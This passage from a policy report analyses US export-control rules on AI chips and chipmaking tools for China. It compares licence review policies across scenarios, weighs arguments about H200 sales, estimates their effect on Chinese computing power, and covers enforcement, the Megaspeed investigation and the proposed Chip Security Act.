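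The Hangzhou company could instead rent 1,000 H200s from an independent Malaysian operator. The chips' combined TPP is about 15.8 million, above the 12 million limit in section 744.24. Anyone who supplies chips to the operator for this purpose needs a licence, and an operator that already has the chips needs one before it takes on the new tenant. BIS reviews these applications case by case. New chips also need a licence because they are going to Malaysia, and BIS's summary gives no review policy for that requirement. The operator will probably have most trouble showing who will ultimately use the computing power, since its tenant is a cloud company that may rent it to others.

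If a buyer in China is on the Entity List, the listing adds a second licence requirement to the one for the chip. The seller cannot truthfully certify that no party to the sale is listed, so the application faces a presumption of denial instead of case-by-case review, even if the buyer's own entry has a milder policy. Working out whether the buyer counts as listed may be the hard part. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the review policy can depend on which company in a group signs the order.

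An American toolmaker that sells an etching machine to a Chinese-owned factory making 7-nanometre processors needs a licence both because of the machine's code and because of what the factory makes. Section 742.6 refers the application to the review policies in section 744.23, which set a presumption of denial. An application to sell the same machine to a factory that makes only older chips gets case-by-case review if nothing in part 744 also requires a licence, so the parties may argue about how advanced the factory is. Even if the factory is clearly advanced, the toolmaker can still seek case-by-case review by pointing to an equivalent foreign machine that needs no licence under section 744.23.

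If a Chinese chip designer wants to buy HBM stacks to package with its own processors, the supplier needs a licence because the memory is classified under 3A090.c, unless the dedicated licence exception applies. The application would face a presumption of denial, whereas one to supply the same stacks to a foreign-owned company in China would get a presumption of approval. The obstacle is the buyer's ownership, which the supplier cannot change by filing more evidence.

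### The same company in different places

A licence application for 1,000 H200s gets case-by-case review if the Hangzhou company will install them in China, a presumption of denial if it will install them in its own building in Malaysia, and case-by-case review if a Malaysian operator will own them and rent them out. If the Hangzhou company rents them in Virginia, nobody needs a licence under section 744.24.

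Review generally becomes stricter as US officials become less able to see what happens to the chips and to stop it. They can inspect a data centre in Virginia. They can threaten the future chip supply of an independent operator in Malaysia, but they have less influence over a Chinese company's site there and can do very little in Hangzhou. Yet the policy for Hangzhou is milder than the one for the Chinese company's site in Malaysia.

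BIS gave no specific reason for keeping the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad. But it wrote that the conditions on sales to China were meant to keep the country's computing capabilities from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That aim suggests one argument for treating the sites abroad differently, because the 50 percent cap counts only exports to China and Macau and would not cover H200s at Chinese-owned sites in Malaysia. BIS could fix this by counting those chips too.

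Diversion is another possible reason, since BIS considers the risk higher than normal in Malaysia. This reason is more convincing for a B200 than for an H200, because an H200 that disappears from a Malaysian data centre would probably end up in China, and a seller could have applied to send it there openly. The government would still lose track of the user, which might be a military laboratory. That is a good reason to require site inspections, which are easier in Malaysia than in Hangzhou. The risk in Malaysia also doesn't explain why the same presumption applies to a Chinese company's data centre in France.

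A commercial motive would fit the pattern better, although BIS has not stated one. A Chinese cloud company with H200s in Malaysia could compete with American cloud companies for customers across the region. It would threaten their business there less if the same chips were in Hangzhou.

### Buying and renting

BIS calls the control on remote access "a logical extension of existing controls" and says in its press release that it aims to bring protections for remote access closer to those for physical shipments. The licence requirements are now closer, but the review policies are not. If renting 1,000 chips in Malaysia is a way around the rule on buying them there, that would support a presumption of denial for both renting and buying.

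An independent operator's power to cut off a tenant limits how long a developer can misuse the chips. But a developer that has finished training a model can copy the weights to China before anyone ends the contract.

The rules for buying and renting differ more for better chips, because section 744.24 has no equivalent of the January limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. An application to sell 400 B200s to the Hangzhou company for use in China faces a presumption of denial. An application to supply 400 B200s to a French operator that will rent them to the same company gets case-by-case review. If the company rents only 300, their combined TPP is about 10.8 million and the section requires no licence. Officials may well refuse the larger rental, but they would start without a presumption of denial, even though BIS kept the B200 out of the easier policy for China.

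### Finished chips and the means of making them

BIS has a firmer basis for treating memory and machines more strictly, though the results can look just as odd at first. Each H200 contains six HBM stacks, so a licence for 75,000 H200s allows 450,000 stacks to go to China. That is enough memory for about 56,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, yet BIS would review an application to export the same stacks on their own to a Chinese chip designer under a presumption of denial.

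BIS aimed the December 2024 rules at China's capability to produce advanced chips, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*. A company that buys an H200 still depends on Nvidia for the next one, while HBM and etching machines help Chinese companies make a replacement. This distinction holds as long as removing memory from finished processors for reuse stays difficult and expensive.

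However, the HBM control has its own weakness. Section 742.6, as it stood in June 2026, required a licence for HBM going to or within China and the other embargoed countries, but did not consider where the recipient was headquartered. It therefore did not cover HBM stacks for a Chinese chip designer's subsidiary in Malaysia, although other rules could still apply, and a finished AI chip would need its own licence to go on to China. For H200s, by contrast, a Chinese company's foreign site gets the stricter treatment, and it is hard to find a reason that supports both arrangements.

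### The six cases side by side

The rows on the etching machine and HBM follow the regulations as of June 2026. BIS mentions no change to either policy in its summary of the November rule.

| Transaction | What triggers the licence | Review policy | Likely sticking point |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s from the US to an unlisted cloud company in China | Chip and destination; possibly section 744.24 | Case by case, with the nine certifications | Controlling what the company's customers do |
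| H200s for the same company's data centre in Malaysia | Headquarters test; Malaysia | Presumption of denial | The site is outside China and Macau |
| 1,000 H200s that a Malaysian operator rents to the company | Section 744.24; Malaysia for new chips | Case by case under section 744.24 | Who uses the computing power in the end |
| H200s for a buyer in China on the Entity List | Chip and listing | Presumption of denial | The seller cannot make the required certification |
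| Etching machine for a Chinese factory making advanced logic chips | Machine's code and section 744.23 | Presumption of denial; case by case if a foreign equivalent needs no licence under that section | How advanced the factory is, or whether an equivalent exists |
| HBM sold separately to a Chinese chip designer | Memory's code and destination | Presumption of denial | The buyer's Chinese ownership |

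## Whether licensed sales serve the purpose of the controls

Supporters and opponents of the H200 licences mostly want an American lead over China in AI, but they disagree about whether selling chips to Chinese companies lengthens or shortens that lead. Events since December 2025 have tested several claims on each side.

### The argument for selling

A US technology policy think tank makes the most detailed case for the sales in ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). It has five main premises:

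1. Chinese companies would rather buy Nvidia's chips than domestic ones, so a ban gives Huawei customers it could not otherwise win.
2. Huawei is a serious rival despite its weaker chips, because it links hundreds or thousands of them into one system.
3. Developers who write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, find it costly to move to Huawei's equivalent, so sales keep them on American technology.
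4. Revenue from China pays for research into the next generation of American chips.
5. The H200 is no longer Nvidia's best product, and China already has plenty of computing power, so the sales give away little.

ITIF opposes the government's 25 percent charge because it takes money that chipmakers could spend on research.

According to Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, stressed revenue and dependence on American software. Fear of Huawei also seems to have strongly influenced the White House. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a Bloomberg report that officials thought Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and expected Huawei to have the capacity to make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

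### The argument against

McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. On this view, chips are the only input through which Washington can slow Chinese AI. Chinese factories can't meet demand for chips, so imported H200s add to Huawei's chips rather than replace them. The Institute for Progress agrees, and expects Beijing to guarantee demand for domestic chips through procurement mandates, whatever sales Washington allows.

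In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu writes that Beijing "buys today to learn today, with the intention to build tomorrow". Michael Horowitz, another contributor, thinks the military competition could peak before the commercial one. If so, a few years of extra computing power could matter to China's armed forces even if American companies eventually win the market.

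McGuire also worries that a bigger supply of chips could let Chinese cloud companies compete with American companies outside China. The Chinese companies have built few large AI data centres abroad because they lack chips.

### Selling less, selling weaker chips or renting

President Trump's policy is a compromise that allows sales of the H200 but not of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. However, developers were still using Hopper chips, the H200's generation, for their most demanding work. By the Institute for Progress's count, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025. The institute also found that developers train leading models on a generation of chips for about four years on average, which would mean using Hopper chips until the end of 2026. An H200 that arrives in 2027 should therefore help a Chinese laboratory less than one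 that arrived when the licences began.

A stricter compromise would allow only weaker chips like the H20, as US policy did until April 2025. But in September 2025, soon after Washington cleared the H20 again, Beijing told its companies not to buy Nvidia's chips. McGuire thinks Beijing was negotiating for better chips, while ITIF thinks it was protecting Chinese chipmakers. Beijing kept restricting purchases after Washington offered the H200, which fits ITIF's explanation better.

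Phillips-Robins (2025) argues in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that the number of chips sold matters more than which model they are. He proposes approving them in small batches and holding back each batch until Beijing makes concessions, for example on rare earths. Washington did something similar in the Gulf, where it promised millions of chips in May 2025 and had approved 35,000 six months later. He thought selling China a couple of hundred thousand H200s would probably leave the United States with a heavy advantage, but that selling millions could undermine it. BIS had approved nearly 880,000 by May 2026, far more than the lower figure, although deliveries have so far stayed well below it.

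Renting out computing power rather than selling chips would let an operator cut off a customer, but the operator could not take back a model the customer had already trained. McGuire points out in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that the January 2026 rule works against keeping the chips abroad. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned sites outside China, which ensures that the licensed chips will run inside China. McGuire would deny China AI chips altogether.

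### Whether China is short of computing power

ITIF says China has about a quarter of the world's computing capacity, against 44 percent for the United States, and has a surplus after a surge in data centre construction. It cites Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for the view that electricity is a bigger bottleneck than chips.

Those shares appear to describe data centres in general. Older servers add to capacity but are of little use for training a large model. The House Select Committee on China, using data from the research group Epoch AI, puts the American share of AI computing power at roughly 75 percent. ITIF also reports strong Chinese demand for the H200, which is hard to explain if China has enough suitable chips.

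Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. DeepSeek named it as a constraint in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025, according to McGuire. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and China's premier, Li Qiang, have both said that the lack of American chips holds back the country's AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the government was rationing production at the chipmaker SMIC to favour Huawei.

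Some of these speakers have a motive to complain, because their companies want Beijing to approve their purchases. American developers also say they need more chips. The statements are good evidence that Chinese laboratories would use more H200s if they had them, but they don't show how much better the resulting models would be.

### How much the licensed chips could add

Egan and Sanders estimated the effect of the 50 percent cap in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They took Epoch AI's sales data and assumed that Nvidia had sold two million H200s outside China and that AMD had sold MI325Xs equal to another 97,000. They then assumed that 85 percent went to American users:

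(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 890,000 H200-equivalents

Egan and Sanders averaged two forecasts of China's own AI chip output in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Bloomberg expected 600,000, plus 100,000 of the newer 910D, which Egan and Sanders treated as equal to an H100. In total processing performance (TPP), the forecasts are equivalent to about 228,000 and 556,000 H200s, an average of about 390,000.

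The table compares three quantities of American chips with those forecasts, counting every chip as an H200. The figure for deliveries, 80,000, is an estimate based on Nvidia's reported revenue and a price of $30,000 a chip.

| American chips | Multiple of low forecast | Multiple of average | Multiple of high forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80,000 delivered by October 2026 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
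| 879,868 approved by May 2026 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 3,000,000, McGuire's 2025 scenario | 13 | 7.7 | 5.4 |

The approvals could have more than tripled the computing power China added in a year, but the deliveries raised it by roughly a fifth. McGuire's later estimate for the January rule agrees with the CNAS figures. He estimated that a million H200s would increase the AI computing power China installs in 2026 by 250 percent, which implies domestic output equivalent to 400,000 H200s. He based his scenario of three million H200s on Nvidia's sales before the controls, when China supplied 20 to 25 percent of the company's revenue, but licensed sales have not reached that scale.

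*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), equates 900,000 H200s with about two years of Chinese production. It puts that production at 227,400 to 606,400 Hopper-equivalents a year, so the chips could equal between one and a half and four years of output. IAPS expected the cap to grow at first by 150,000 chips a quarter, while CNAS assumed that American purchases of the H200 had almost stopped.

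The Institute for Progress estimated how much computing power the United States and China would each acquire from chips made in 2026. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would acquire 21 to 49 times as much as China. The lower figure counts Blackwell chips at 8-bit speed and the higher one at their faster 4-bit speed, which few developers used for training at the time. With unlimited H200 sales, the United States would acquire only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much. For that estimate, the institute assumed up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and some continued smuggling of Blackwells.

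Combining this baseline with the CNAS average gives a rough estimate of the actual licences' effect. If every approved chip were delivered, a 21-fold lead would shrink to about 6.5-fold and a 49-fold lead to about 15-fold. Counting only the chips delivered by October, they would shrink to about 17-fold and 41-fold.

All these estimates leave out the chips China already had, and they compare chips by their specifications. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100, so TPP probably understates what an H200 adds. But Phillips-Robins expects some licensed chips to replace ones that Chinese companies would have smuggled or rented, which would reduce the net gain.

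In the CNAS data, AMD's sales are equivalent to 97,000 H200s, or about 74,000 MI325Xs. The cap would then allow only about 31,000 MI325Xs for China, but BIS approved at least 225,000 AMD chips. AMD may have sold many more chips than Epoch AI estimated, or the licences may cover other models that meet the January limits. If neither is true, AMD cannot ship the full amount without exceeding the cap.

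### Whether sales hold back Huawei

ITIF's claim about customers depends on Chinese companies choosing their own chips. Many prefer Nvidia's, but Beijing decides how many they may buy. In early 2026 it authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Wang and Delach, and considered requiring a quota of domestic chips with every order. Customs officials had earlier told agents that H200s could not enter, and companies heard that they should buy them only when "necessary". Nvidia can't take much business from Huawei while Beijing lets in foreign chips only to fill gaps in domestic supply.

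Huawei's limited production further weakens the claim. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, H200 sales won't reduce its own sales until its production catches up with demand. Its CloudMatrix system doesn't remove that limit, because it uses 384 chips to compete with an Nvidia system that uses 72. McGuire calculated that, even on generous assumptions, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks.

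The argument about software has better support, some of it from China. Wang and Delach found warnings in People's Daily and the Chinese business press that CUDA locks customers in and puts domestic chipmakers at a disadvantage. But Beijing has responded by pushing developers towards Huawei. The Institute for Progress reports that the government made DeepSeek use Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run as a result. Alibaba, one of the largest licensed buyers, has released its own AI chip, the Zhenwu 810E.

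Licensing also makes dependence on US chips less attractive to Chinese companies. Those that had planned around the H20 lost their supply without warning in April 2025, and Chinese commentators cite that as a reason not to rely on the H200. The more readily Washington uses licences as leverage, as Phillips-Robins recommends, the more reason Chinese developers have to leave CUDA. This makes it hard to use the same chips both to keep those developers dependent and to exert leverage over China.

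Sales of H200-class chips to China have added little to American research funds so far. They made up about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October. Selling all the approved chips at $30,000 each would bring in about $26 billion, less than a quarter of Nvidia's revenue for three months. The gain would be smaller if newly made H200s displaced other Nvidia products, which is likely while memory is scarce. CNAS reports that SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, had sold its entire output for 2026.

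Evidence from 2026 supports the view of opponents of licensed sales that licensed chips would mostly add to China's supply. Their larger forecasts have not come true, mainly because the Chinese government let in so few of the chips.

### Checking chips after delivery

A post-shipment check is a visit by US officials to confirm that goods are where the licence says and that the buyer is using them as promised. In China, BIS has to arrange visits through the Ministry of Commerce, so it can't easily make surprise visits. Since October 2022, BIS has given foreign governments 60 days to allow a check before it starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List, and another 60 days before it starts the process of adding it to the Entity List. China allowed more visits after that, and BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List in December 2022.

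The threat of listing is less convincing against Tencent or Alibaba. Listing either would cause a major dispute with Beijing, and the administration has reportedly held back listings of much smaller companies to avoid one. BIS also has few people to send. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, most covering several countries.

If an officer gets access to a buyer's site, they can count the servers. A buyer with 75,000 H200s has about 9,400 eight-chip servers, so the officer would need to check a sample, which is feasible. But the officer can't tell from the servers who logs in to them or where a trained model has gone. CNAS considers it "virtually impossible" to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips through the cloud, partly because Chinese law obliges companies to assist the security services. It cites research from Georgetown University's Center for Security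 and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

IAPS concludes that BIS has "almost zero leverage" once the chips are in China, because a company that has bought hundreds of thousands may not need more. But BIS's leverage depends on how many chips have arrived. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August 2026, out of 150,000 licensed, so both still had a lot to lose. BIS would keep its leverage longer if it licensed smaller batches, which is the practical argument for Phillips-Robins's approach.

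### Penalties and prosecutions

A wilful violation of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. BIS can also impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction. These penalties are a much more serious threat to an American exporter than to a data centre manager in Hangzhou, whom US police can't arrest. McGuire doubts that the Commerce Department could often prove that an exporter knew a certification was false, since the exporter relies on what its customer says.

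The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The cases involve "billions of dollars' worth" of chips. At $30,000 each, $2 billion would buy about 67,000 H200s, nearly as many as Nvidia appears to have delivered under licence. The departments also claim an eighteen-fold increase in penalties over the Biden administration. That figure covers all export control cases, however, and a few large settlements can account for such a rise.

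On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 policy, the Justice Department made public one of the larger smuggling cases. It said a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in the case, which involved at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Legal sales might reduce demand for smuggled H200s, but they would not affect demand for Blackwells, which Chinese companies still can't get a licence for in practice.

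### The Megaspeed investigation

The New York Times reported in 2025 that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation since 2024, had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia technology. During the June 2025 inspection, officials also interviewed the company's chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the lead in the criminal investigation.

Singapore's police found no offence but gave Megaspeed's chief executive a warning and barred her from re-entering the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations in Singapore continue. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until about 17 months after the inspection.

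The US government's handling of the Megaspeed case is disputed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises New York Times reports, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026) reports that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 amid national security concerns. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls that month's rule on remote access the first policy response to the scandal.

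The tracker listed no public charges on 1 December. A week later, the Justice Department charged an executive who had worked with Megaspeed, alleging that the executive redirected Nvidia chips to China, according to Holt (2026), in *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips*. No court has yet tested the allegation.

Megaspeed was a customer outside China, so the case is weak evidence about whether licensed buyers in China keep their promises. It is better evidence that enforcement is slow. US officials took at least two years to bring a charge, even with an on-site inspection, Nvidia's sales records and help from a friendly police force.

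### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make it easier to discover that a chip has moved. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would require the Commerce Secretary to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad, within a year of enactment. The department would choose whether the mechanism is software, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits.

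The most demanding option is a location signal, or "ping". A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which shows only the chip's maximum distance from the server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away.

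The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. CNAS had reported in January that Nvidia was developing technology of this kind, which makes Foster's account more believable.

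Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company could prepare for "periodic" audits because they need not be random. The objection is sound, and the department could address it by choosing pings or requiring unannounced visits.

The bill would do more to combat smuggling than to enforce the H200 licences. Its test is whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", and a licensed H200 in Hangzhou is already in China. A location ping could show that the chip had moved to another province, but probably not that it had moved across the city, and it could not identify someone using the chip remotely.

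The House added the bill to its annual defence bill in early December 2026, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 8 December that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days. If the one-year deadline stays in the final text, the Commerce Department could have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.
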